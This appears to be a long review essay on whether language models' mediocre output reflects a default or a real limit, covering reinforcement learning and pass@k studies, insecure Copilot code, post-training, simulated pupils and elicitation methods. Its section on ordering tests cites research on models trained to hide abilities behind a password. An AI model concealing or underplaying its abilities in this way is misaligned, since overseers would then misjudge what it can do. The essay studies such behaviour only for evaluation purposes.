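In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model answered wrongly under greedy decoding but correctly after training. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. It succeeded in 23.5 per cent of single attempts and solved 60 per cent of the problems within four. On these problems, training had made an unreliable ability reliable. However, the problems were fairly easy, and the sample is small enough that up to about 10 per cent of such fixes could still involve something the base model can't do.

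Much of the early gain in their main experiment, on a similar small model, came from how the model presented its answers. They scored answers both strictly, requiring the format used in training, and leniently, requiring only the right result. Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. They also steered the untrained model with internal features that training had strengthened, mostly features for formatting and laying out steps. This raised the strict score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the level that training reached, but changed the lenient score only modestly.

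Longer training did more, raising the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent when Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps. They call this a modest gain in reasoning, and formatting can't explain it. But the score measures single attempts, so the model may only have become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Du and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, for the stronger claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

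The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose, but the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it. The paper suggests that sharpening appears because the model has already learned solutions to the same questions, which leaves little to discover through reinforcement learning.

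This can't fully explain the earlier results, since Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and still found sharpening. However, those base models had finished pretraining and may have been trained on many worked solutions. The largest $k$ in Bansal and colleagues' work was 32, so their base model might also have caught up if given more attempts. Their gains were also unreliable, since some early runs failed to improve and the researchers report the ones that did. What the model had learned beforehand still limited what reinforcement learning could do. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning.

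### How far the disagreement can be explained

| Work | Starting model | Task | Largest $k$ | Result at that $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Finished base models | Mathematics | 128 to 1,024 | Base models ahead |
| Du and colleagues | Small mathematics model | School mathematics | 64 | Base model solves all 29 problems that training fixed |
| Bansal and colleagues | Unfinished base models | School mathematics | 32 | Trained models ahead |
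| Zhai and colleagues | Assistant | Dependent searches | 64 | Trained model ahead by 4 problems in 100 |
| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | Biomedical reports | 16 | Trained agent ahead |

The choice of $k$ probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. The clearest reports of added ability stop at 16 or 32 attempts, while the clearest reports of sharpening go into the hundreds. Both can be right, because a trained model can be far ahead of its base model at $k=16$ and behind it at $k=256$. Which range matters depends on the purpose. A user who gets one answer benefits from reliability whatever its source, but supporting a claim that the base model *couldn't* do something requires a large $k$.

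The type of task matters too, because differences in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Suppose an agent must get 30 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 800 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is less than 8 per cent. If the rate per step rises to 95 per cent, it completes the task in 21 per cent of attempts, and at least one success in 64 is almost certain. The agent can improve this much without learning any new kind of step. The results for agents may therefore differ from those for short mathematics problems even if training does the same thing in both.

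The effect of longer training is less clear. In Yue and colleagues' run, more training lowered pass@256, while the work on prolonged training claims the opposite. The choice of problems may matter as much as the number of steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can take a model beyond its base model.

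For short mathematics problems and small open models, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more reliable. It doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can never add ability, and none of these comparisons used a leading commercial model. A stronger test would start with problems that the base model fails to solve in 3,000 attempts each, which puts its success rate on each below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The experimenters would keep those problems out of the training, check the reasoning behind any later success, and give the base model another 3,000 attempts at each problem to see how many it solves by chance. If the trained model then solved many of them in a few attempts, greater reliability alone would be a poor explanation.

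## Typical and exceptional work by deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small models or models that researchers had altered. Tests of deployed models use realistic tasks and much stronger models, but the experimenter has less control. Outsiders can't tell how good the best source in a commercial model's training data was, and they see only the combined effect of imitation, post-training, hidden instructions and sampling settings. These tests can show that a model does typical work by default, and sometimes that it can do better, but they rarely show which stage of development set the level.

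### Insecure code

Security flaws are common in working programs because a flawed program usually runs as well as a safe one. For example, a login page may insert whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. Honest visitors will notice nothing, but an attacker can type part of a command and read other people's data. This is called SQL injection, and the usual fix is a short change that sends the typed text to the database separately from the command. A model that omits the fix may not have learned about the problem, or it may be finishing the file as many programmers would.

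In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, which is based on the Codex models and completes code as a programmer types. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 89 incomplete programs. An obvious way to finish each one could introduce a known type of security weakness that was not already there. The researchers requested up to 25 completions of each program, discarded those with serious syntax errors, and checked the rest by hand or with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known flaws. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

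Pearce and colleagues describe Copilot as producing the completion most likely to follow the existing code, which need not be the most secure one. This fits the view that models only default to typical work, but the finding that about 40 per cent of Copilot's programs were vulnerable doesn't confirm it. The researchers chose situations in which a flaw was likely, so the figure can't be compared with the share of flawed code on GitHub. A fair comparison would require knowing how often programmers leave the same flaws in the same 89 situations. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs worked, so a program that did nothing useful could still pass the security check.

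The researchers expected features of a prompt unrelated to its meaning to affect the quality of the code, and tested variations on one SQL injection scenario. One such feature is the author's name at the top of a file. Like StarCoder's prefix, the name contains no programming advice, so safer completions under a careful programmer's name would suggest that the model only defaults to typical code and isn't limited to it.

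A model's ability to repair its own code is another kind of evidence. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examines Copilot code that developers had used in real projects, and reports that Copilot Chat, the conversational version, could fix security problems in it to some extent. A successful repair suggests that the system had knowledge it didn't use when writing the code. This evidence is weaker when the request names the flaw and its location, because the request then supplies much of the information needed for the repair.

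*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that later versions of Copilot improved but still produced insecure code. It also cites a study of Copilot code from GitHub projects in which 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript snippets had security problems. That figure is lower than 40 per cent, but the difference doesn't measure how much Copilot improved, because the snippets came from ordinary work rather than from tasks chosen to elicit flaws, and developers had probably already rejected some of the worst suggestions.

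None of these figures describes the models of late 2026. To find out whether a current model's flaws come from a default rather than a limit, a tester needs to measure, on the same tasks, how often the model writes flawed code on a plain request, how often it does so after a reminder to write secure code, and how well it finds flaws in its own programs.

| After a security reminder | Finding flaws in its own code | Most likely reading |
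|---|---|---|
| Much safer, and it still works | Good or poor | Behavioural default |
| Little safer | Good | The model can recognise the flaws, but a general reminder doesn't lead it to avoid them |
| Little safer | Poor | Capacity limitation, if other prompts and light training fail as well |
| Safer, but it often doesn't work | Good or poor | The model may be unable to make code both safe and useful, or it may be leaving out the risky features |

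Suppose 40 of 100 programs are flawed when the model gets a plain request and 10 are flawed when it also gets a reminder, while the same number of programs work in both cases. About 30 of the flaws were then defaults. The tester could then ask the model to review the 10 programs that are still flawed, mixed with safe ones. The safe programs are needed because a model that labels every program flawed will catch every flaw, much as the small model in Villuri and colleagues' logic test accepted every conclusion. If the model identifies most of the flawed programs and repairs them without a hint, having it write and then review its programs would remove those flaws too. If it finds nothing wrong with them, it probably lacks the knowledge.

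### The pull towards probable answers

Vulnerable code is often common, so it is hard to tell whether a model wrote it because it was common. Tasks with a single correct answer avoid this problem, because the experimenter can vary how common the answer is without changing the procedure for finding it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Embers of autoregression* with 11 tasks and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores.

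| Task | What varies | Probable or common version | Improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence by moving each letter 13 places | The given sentence | 21% | 11% |
| Translating English into Pig Latin, a children's word game | The variant of the game | 42% | 23% |

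GPT-4 also miscounted when the right total was 29, but not when it was 30, a number people write much more often. Across the tasks, accuracy depended more on the probability of the answer than on the probability of the input.

A simple model of the cipher task shows why a probable answer might help. If a model is unsure what a coded text $x$ means, it can weigh each candidate sentence $y$ by how well it fits the code and by how likely anyone is to write it:

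$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose the model's reading of the code favours the correct sentence over a similar wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence is then 5 times as likely overall. If the model reads the code more accurately and favours the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, the correct sentence is 100 times as likely, although it is just as unusual as before. The preference for common text can therefore cause an error only where the model is also uncertain about the task.

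The low scores are therefore hard to attribute to either a default or a lack of ability, since both contribute. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models, not that the models can't produce them. They used plain prompts and note that other prompts, such as a request to reason step by step, can raise accuracy substantially. Working through a cipher letter by letter should help by making the decoding more certain, and models trained to reason do this without being asked. These models should therefore be less affected, but any remaining uncertainty would still favour the common answer.

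The high scores can mislead too. A model could restore a reversed sentence by arranging its words in the only order that makes sense, without reversing them. Some of GPT-4's 97 per cent may come from such guesses. If so, its skill at reversal lies somewhere between its scores on ordinary and strange sentences.

The effect suggests that in open-ended work, a model will do best where good work is also common, as with a standard program for sorting a list. An unusual design that suits one company's problem may be improbable text, so the model may revert to the standard design even if it can write the unusual one. McCoy and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but none of the tasks in the table tests it.

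### How post-training changes the typical level

McCoy and colleagues explained their results by next-word prediction alone and left the effects of instruction training for later work. The assistants people use have had that training, in which developers reward answers that users or automatic checks prefer. This shifts the default from what someone on the web would probably write to what a helpful assistant would write. If we view the model as a mixture of novice and expert authors, the training gives nearly all the probability to one kind of author, whatever the prompt.

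Assistants often work at a higher level than is typical of the web, but their range is narrower. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four assistants made from each by different post-training methods. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, both the base models and the assistants chose 7 most often, but the assistants did so by a much larger margin. By a standard statistical measure, the assistants' answers were typically ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, and adjusting the temperature didn't solve the problem.

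The researchers then asked for ten numbers at once. The assistants' numbers were much more evenly spread, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four assistants came closer to an even spread than the base model did. This is evidence that the unevenness was partly a default, since a different request reduced it. But the sequences still weren't random. The assistants most often gave ten different numbers, which a random process would do only about once in 650 sequences. The base models, like a random process, most often repeated a number three times.

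Being predictable hurts a model's results in competitive games. Each model played against a program that was given the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks evenly among the three moves breaks even against any opponent. In a version of hide-and-seek with one seeker and one search per round, a hider who chooses evenly among the hiding places wins about 86 per cent of rounds. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models. The three Tulu and Llama assistants in it differ only in their post-training.

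| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuned on examples only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama, Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Training on examples alone did less damage than the fuller recipes, which add preference training and, for Tulu, reinforcement learning. All of these assistants came from the same base model, so different pretraining data can't explain the gap between them and it.

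West and Potts also held a small contest in which people judged poems. The base models wrote the most original poems, while the assistants tended to write pleasant ones, so whether post-training improved the work depends on what the reader wanted. Someone who samples an assistant many times in search of an exceptional poem may get many versions of the same pleasant one, and the extra attempts would then reveal little about what the underlying network can write. The study covers one family of models from 2024, and a game against an opponent that can read the model's probabilities is a harsh test. The results support the claim that post-training can hide variety that a base model shows, but they don't measure how much variety the newest assistants have lost.

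### Imitating people with less skill

Current assistants often show too much knowledge when asked to play someone less capable, whereas a base model might be expected to write like an average person unless something calls for more. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old and states the melting point of iron as 1,538 °C. They propose a way to strengthen the influence of such instructions while the model is writing, without retraining it. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of simulated pupils, calls the problem competence leakage, because knowledge that the pupil shouldn't have leaks into the performance.

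Education researchers would like to test exam questions and teaching software on simulated pupils, which requires models that can perform like typical pupils. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 questions from an American national test for grades 4, 8 and 12, and used item response theory to place the models and real pupils on the same scale. With no instruction about grade, the strong general models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling a model to answer like a pupil in a certain grade changed its score, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

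Memory gives a cleaner test, because people's limits are well known. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat a list of 6.88 digits on average. Every model repeated lists of 20 without error. The researchers measured the resemblance between the two sets of scores as

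$$\text{Humanlikeness}=1-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F_X(t)-F_Y(t)|\,dt$$

Here $F_X(t)$ is the share of people who score $t$ or less, and $F_Y(t)$ is the share of models' attempts that do, after scores are rescaled by the range of possible scores. Identical distributions give a value of 1. If digit scores can run from 0 to 20, a model that always scores 20 gets a value of about 0.34.

Telling the models to act as human participants changed nothing on the digit task. Adding that people have limited memory made only a few models more human-like, including one version of Qwen3 that gained 0.55. On a task about keeping track of who lives where, both prompts made GPT-5.4 less human-like, by 0.13. Most models became clearly more human-like only when retelling a story.

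Restricting the information available to a model worked better than describing the restriction to it. Wang and colleagues had each model save what it read as at most four short notes, then answer from the notes alone. This raised the digit score of one small Qwen3 model by 0.61. It made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about a Wikipedia passage, presumably because a strong model can fit most of the answers into four notes. The notes also didn't always reproduce the human pattern of forgetting, even where the average score was right. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar method for reading tests, passing the text through a narrow working memory before a simulated pupil answers.

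These failures are compatible with the earlier tests of personas, in which roles with little knowledge generally lowered scores, because lowering a score is easier than making the right mistakes. An assistant playing a child can answer wrongly on purpose, but to resemble a particular child it has to miss the questions that child would miss and get the rest right. The size of the drop also varies. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* mentions a study in which instructions to play a weak or a strong learner changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

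*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) calls models' inability to suppress knowledge a fundamental capability gap. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the only prompts it tried for this purpose, which contained no examples. Its list of limitations suggests that examples of real pupils' mistakes or fine-tuning on pupils' answers might help.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026) suggests that part of models' failure to imitate weaker pupils is a default. Suppose someone drives to a town at 60 kilometres an hour and back at 40. The average speed is 48, because the slower leg takes longer, but many pupils will answer 50. A model playing a pupil tends to answer 48, using its knowledge to solve the problem. If it has to predict what a particular pupil will do, the same knowledge helps it work out where the pupil departs from the right method. In the study, role-playing models showed more competence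 than the pupils they were playing, and modelling the learner's behaviour explicitly reduced this. The result is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between making an error and predicting one.

Jiao and colleagues also point out that asking a language model to perform at a certain level doesn't establish that it does. They cite evidence that simulated novices may keep an expert's reasoning, including *LLMs are too smart to be average* (Guo, Shi and Li, 2026). Unlike their chess model, which had ratings as labels, an assistant told to act like a grade 5 pupil may have had no label in its training data that reliably indicated that level.

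The results show that these assistants can exceed the average person's level on school questions and short-term recall, but not that they exceed the typical level of their training data. Much of the text about school mathematics comes from textbooks, teachers and worked solutions, so a model that accurately imitated it would also beat the average pupil.

### Whether stronger models imitate people worse

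If post-training and greater ability both make a model behave less like ordinary people, the strongest assistants should be the worst at imitating them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports evidence for this from 15 social science experiments, in which each model played 4,277 virtual participants. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distorted the distribution of human answers more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did, a less capable model. Chiron, which the researchers built by adapting Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came closest to the human distribution.

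The stronger models also exaggerated the effects that the experiments were meant to detect. Cohen's $d$, the usual measure of effect size, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. The average error in $d$ was 0.80 for the Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three stronger ones. A loss of variety could produce such errors without changing the average answers. If two groups' averages differ by 0.2 points and the standard deviation within each group is 1, $d$ is 0.2. If the virtual participants nearly all give the same answer and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, $d$ rises to 2. In one pair of conditions, each of the three stronger models gave answers with no variation.

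*CogGym* (2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments, found no such trend. Only 11 of the experiments had reported human accuracy. On those, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's answers resembled people's more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This correlation was 0.72, but with so few experiments the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

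The two results are compatible. *CogGym* uses experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so a model that makes fewer mistakes also resembles them more. When people do badly, as in repeating 20 digits, greater accuracy makes a model resemble them less. In many social science experiments there is no correct answer, but a model can still fail by giving everyone the same opinion. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the most advanced models imitated human memory better than weaker ones, but all of their models started near the maximum score, leaving little room for a trend in either direction.

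### Results that no person had reached

An assistant that repeats 20 digits after one reading does better than any ordinary person, but this advantage comes from the system's design and has little to do with the quality of its training data. The network can look back at every digit in its context, while a person has to remember them. A person with the list on paper could also repeat all 20.

New mathematics is a better test of whether human text limits what a model can do. When a system proves a statement that no mathematician had managed to prove, the proof can't have been in its training data unless someone had published it somewhere obscure and mathematicians had missed it. A careful literature search can show that this is unlikely, and mathematicians can check the proof whatever its origin. One such result is enough to refute the claim that a system built on human text can never do something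 no human has done.

The proof does not show which part of the system made it possible. It may combine methods that different specialists had each written about, which imitation allows in principle, as Abreu and colleagues showed on a small scale with invented facts. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a method it couldn't use before, or only made it more reliable at one it already had. The pass@k experiments did not settle which of these reinforcement learning does. The success may also be due mostly to search, since a program that recognises valid proofs can pick one out from thousands of failed attempts.

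The developer could give the base model the same number of attempts and the same checker, as in the pass@k tests. If the base model also found a proof, imitation and search would be enough to explain the result. The developer would also have to report how many problems the system tried and failed to solve, because a list of successes selected from many failures shows what a system can sometimes do but is weak evidence of how well it answers an ordinary request.

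## How the diagnosis decides the intervention

A developer whose model does mediocre work can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon or spend months training a replacement. The right choice depends on whether the model only defaults to mediocre work or can't do better. The tests that distinguish these two cases vary widely in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and stop once a fix works well enough or the next test would cost more than it could save.

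### The order of the tests

| Test, from cheapest to dearest | What a clear gain justifies | What a failure justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Cues and worked examples in the prompt | Keeping the prompt, and stopping if the work is now good enough | Only moving on to the next test |
| Many samples | Selecting among samples, or training the model on its own successes | Some doubt about the ability, which grows with the number of attempts |
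| Fine-tuning on a few good examples | Using the fine-tuned model, if the gain reaches problems unlike the examples | Treating the model as probably limited, if many samples also failed |
| Measuring and changing the activations | Looking for a better way to elicit the ability | Little, because the probe may have missed the information |
| Larger training | Using the result, without concluding that the skill was there before | Changing the data, the tools or the model itself |

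When a method fails at one stage, the next stage is still worth trying, because methods don't always rank in the same order. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of eliciting abilities from models trained to hide them behind a password. A summary of the paper reports that fine-tuning worked best, worked examples and prefilled replies did reasonably well, and steering was ineffective. But on some of Niyigaba and colleagues' locked models, worked examples did far better than fine-tuning.

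Fine-tuning on a few examples is informative because it can teach a model so little, and some researchers limit it even more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 characters of plain text. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

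*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewards a model's attempts at random. If the model's score still rises, it can't have learned from the rewards which answers were correct. It may still have learned to make better use of the information in the question, so a gain shows that the ability was easy to bring out, not that the model could already use it reliably.

Measuring activations comes fourth because it requires labelled examples, a researcher's time and access to the weights, and finding the information doesn't improve the output. But evidence of unused knowledge can help a developer estimate how much training a fix will take. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identifiers of terms in a medical catalogue. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already knew something about the term that greedy decoding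 did not reliably produce.

### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, models A and B each solve 30 per cent of 400 programming problems on one attempt. Hidden tests check each program on many inputs, so a lucky guess is unlikely to pass.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30% | 30% |
| Expert cue | 33% | 31% |
| At least one success in 64 samples | 88% | 42% |
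| After 16 demonstrations, on topics they did not cover | 79% | 35% |

The two models look alike when given the expert cue. With 400 problems at this level of accuracy, the difference between two separate sets of answers has a standard error of about three percentage points, so either gain could be due to chance. A developer who stopped testing here might conclude that both models had reached their limit and pay to replace them.

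Repeated sampling distinguishes the two models. If their 30 per cent scores are averages over all 64 attempts, B succeeds about 71 per cent of the time on the problems it solves at least once, and about 83 per cent of its failures are on problems it never solves. Making B perfectly reliable on the problems it already solves at least once would raise its score only to 42 per cent. A solves a much wider range of problems at least once but succeeds on them only about 34 per cent of the time, so the same improvement would raise its score to 88 per cent.

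The demonstrations support the same diagnosis. They raise A's score by 49 points on topics they did not cover, which brings it most of the way to its score with 64 samples. A's default needs to change, and the version fine-tuned on 16 examples may already be good enough. If the user can supply tests for each program, the developer could instead leave the weights unchanged and have the system pick a sample that passes.

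B's five-point gain might come from learning the format or from chance. B probably needs to learn something new, and its slow start doesn't show how well a larger training set would work. Donoway and colleagues describe tasks in which a model has to see an example of every component before it can generalise fully. If there were 50 equally common components, a model would need about 225 random examples on average to see each one at least once, and 16 examples would leave at least 34 unseen. The developer could train B on several hundred examples before paying for a much larger run.

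A strong or narrow default could still produce B's results, as it did in the locked model Oak, whose hidden ability barely responded to demonstrations from other tasks. A developer building a product can accept the risk of a wrong diagnosis. If the problems measured a dangerous skill, the results in the table wouldn't be enough to declare B incapable of it.

### Four regimes of post-training

Choosing how to train B requires a finer distinction than the one between a default and a limit. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases its distinction on accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget for sampling, search and training. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that it is far too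 unlikely to write in practice. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. The choice between fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning does not determine which of the two happens.

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

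$$q^*(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the original model was right once in 1,000 attempts, the ideal trained model is right 96 per cent of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the ideal trained model is right only about once in 45,000. In practice, training would do nothing for the second model, because it would never sample a correct answer to reward. The same training can therefore produce a large gain or none, depending on how often the original model was already right.

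Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four regimes. The table pairs each with suitable interventions.

| Regime | What the original model does | Suitable interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the desired behaviour readily, and good demonstrations of it exist | A better prompt or light fine-tuning |
| Reweighting of rare behaviour | Seldom succeeds on one attempt, but succeeds within many | Selection among samples, fine-tuning on the selected successes, or reinforcement learning |
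| Discovery across a barrier | Can't reliably get through the unlikely intermediate steps that lead to success | Search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, tools, or reinforcement learning combined with these |
| Unsupported behaviour | Never produces anything that training could strengthen | New data, tools that supply what is missing, a different architecture or a larger model |

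Li and Liu write about training, but prompts belong in the first row too, since the behaviour is already likely in some contexts. Most of Model A's problems belong in the second row. B's unsolved problems could belong in the third or fourth, and its scores don't show which. The developer could find out by giving B the first half of a correct solution. If B can often finish the program, it has part of the skill, and search or rewards for intermediate steps might help it learn the rest. If it can neither finish the program nor recognise a correct next step, search would have no useful steps to keep, and B needs new information or a better network.

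The boundaries between regimes depend on how many samples are drawn, because more samples can reveal rarer successes. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single agreed way to estimate accessible support. They also define the unsupported regime as having an original probability of exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in a language model. In practice, "unsupported" has to mean too unlikely for any method to find with the compute available.

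### Objections to the framework

Li and Liu respond to four objections. The first is that reinforcement learning can create abilities. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often easier than writing a good one, so a reward may lead a model to strategies that nobody demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that this can happen but attribute it to the combination of the reward with search, interaction or new information. This reply is useful to a developer, who needs to know which parts of a system to pay for, but it risks making the framework impossible to refute, because a training run nearly always includes some process that could be given as the cause. A fair test would keep the search the same and compare training with and without the reward.

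The second objection is that fine-tuning on demonstrations is mere imitation and so must be weaker than reinforcement learning. Li and Liu reply that its limits depend on the source of the demonstrations, which can be a search program, a stronger model, or the model's own rare successes. An experiment that compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary human answers may therefore measure the value of the checker that picks out good attempts. Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on answers selected by the same checker. For model A, this might show that fine-tuning, the simpler method, is enough.

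A third objection is to the paper's use of the physics terms "energy", "basin" and "barrier". Li and Liu accept that language models are not physical systems in equilibrium, and claim only that the formula above has the same form as one in physics. The choice of intervention does not depend on the metaphor.

The last objection is that the framework neglects how training proceeds step by step. Two methods with the same ideal result can behave very differently during training, and one may be unstable or make the model forget other skills. Li and Liu agree that this matters, but argue that how much depends on the regime. Many methods can stabilise a behaviour that is already common, but a rare one improves only if training happens to sample it. The omission is a serious limitation for anyone using the framework to choose a method. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on four examples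 gave very different scores from run to run, which the framework alone would not have predicted.

### Filtering or labelling low-quality data

When a model needs new training, the developer has to decide what to do with mediocre text. Filtering it out should raise the model's default quality, but also discards whatever the model could have learned from it. Labelling keeps the text and marks its quality, so that a user can later ask for better text.

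Filtering seems to help mainly by making training easier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies filters that keep the documents most similar to a small high-quality collection. It argues that these filters help because messy data is hard to learn from, and that with perfect training, unfiltered data would always be best.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens as training gets closer to that ideal. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, keeping between 2 and 50 per cent of the sample. The smallest models did better on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, predicted held-out text best after training on the whole sample. Adding pages with their words in random order also improved large enough models,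 perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would need about $10^{30}$ operations to beat a standard filter, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce. They also expect false statements to do more harm than junk, since a model often trained on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a brief check of four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer to an exam question were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. That ratio could be much lower for conspiracy theories and other subjects on which many writers share an error.

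Their main measure was how well a model predicts text, which is weak evidence of the quality of what it writes by default. A model trained on everything may learn more and still write like a typical web page. Labels could change that default without giving up the extra data.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (*Introspective X Training*, 2026) had a language model grade documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each document. They trained two models of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, one with labels on part of its data and one without. The model trained with labels averaged 48.7 across eight tests, and the other averaged 43.1. The model trained without labels could also use them in its test prompts, so the gain depended on training with them.

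Cui and colleagues also compared labelling with filtering. They trained on mathematical text from only the top quality level, the top two or the top three, with labels in every case. For the same amount of computation, keeping more levels gave better results. Training on the top level alone eventually made the model worse, probably because it saw the same few documents too often. They conclude that labelling the whole range is better than filtering it, but this comparison left out the bottom two levels. It also can't show what the labels added, because every version had them. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) describes a cleaner design for robot models, in which plain imitation, filtering, weighting and labelling all start from the same 5,000 demonstrations and get the same training budget.

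Labelling also requires someone to find out which label to use. With the weights fixed, the mathematics model in *Introspective X Training* scored 28.7 per cent on GSM8K with the label "low", 49.4 with "high" and 52.1 with "medium". "High" was not the best label on any of the four mathematics and programming tests. In the programming data, only about 3.5 per cent of documents were labelled "high", and Cui and colleagues describe those as unusually uniform in style.

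A label can also change things other than quality. In another of their models, the label "high" cut the score on short programming problems from 49.6 to 21.8 per cent, mainly because the model gave its functions more descriptive names than the ones used in the tests. When the prompt supplied the names, the model scored 52.1 per cent with no label, 59.4 with "high" and 61.5 with "low", so asking for better work can't explain the gain.

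None of this is a reason to retrain a model like A, because a few demonstrations can change its default. Labels would help B only if the available data contains enough examples of the missing skill to learn from. If it doesn't, the developer has to find or create better data first.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer who mistakes a default for an inability pays for training that a prompt or a few examples could have replaced. One who mistakes an inability for a default keeps rewriting prompts for a model that can't improve. The first mistake usually costs more, because training is more expensive than prompting. A further test is worth running if

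$$c<p\,d\,C$$

where $c$ is the cost of the test, $p$ is the chance that the model has a default, $d$ is the chance that the test would reveal it, and $C$ is the cost of the training it would save. Suppose the test costs \$5,000 and the training \$1 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a default and the test would reveal it 80 per cent of the time, the expected saving is \$80,000. If earlier failures have reduced the chance of a default to 0.5 per cent, the expected saving is \$4,000, and it is time to stop testing.

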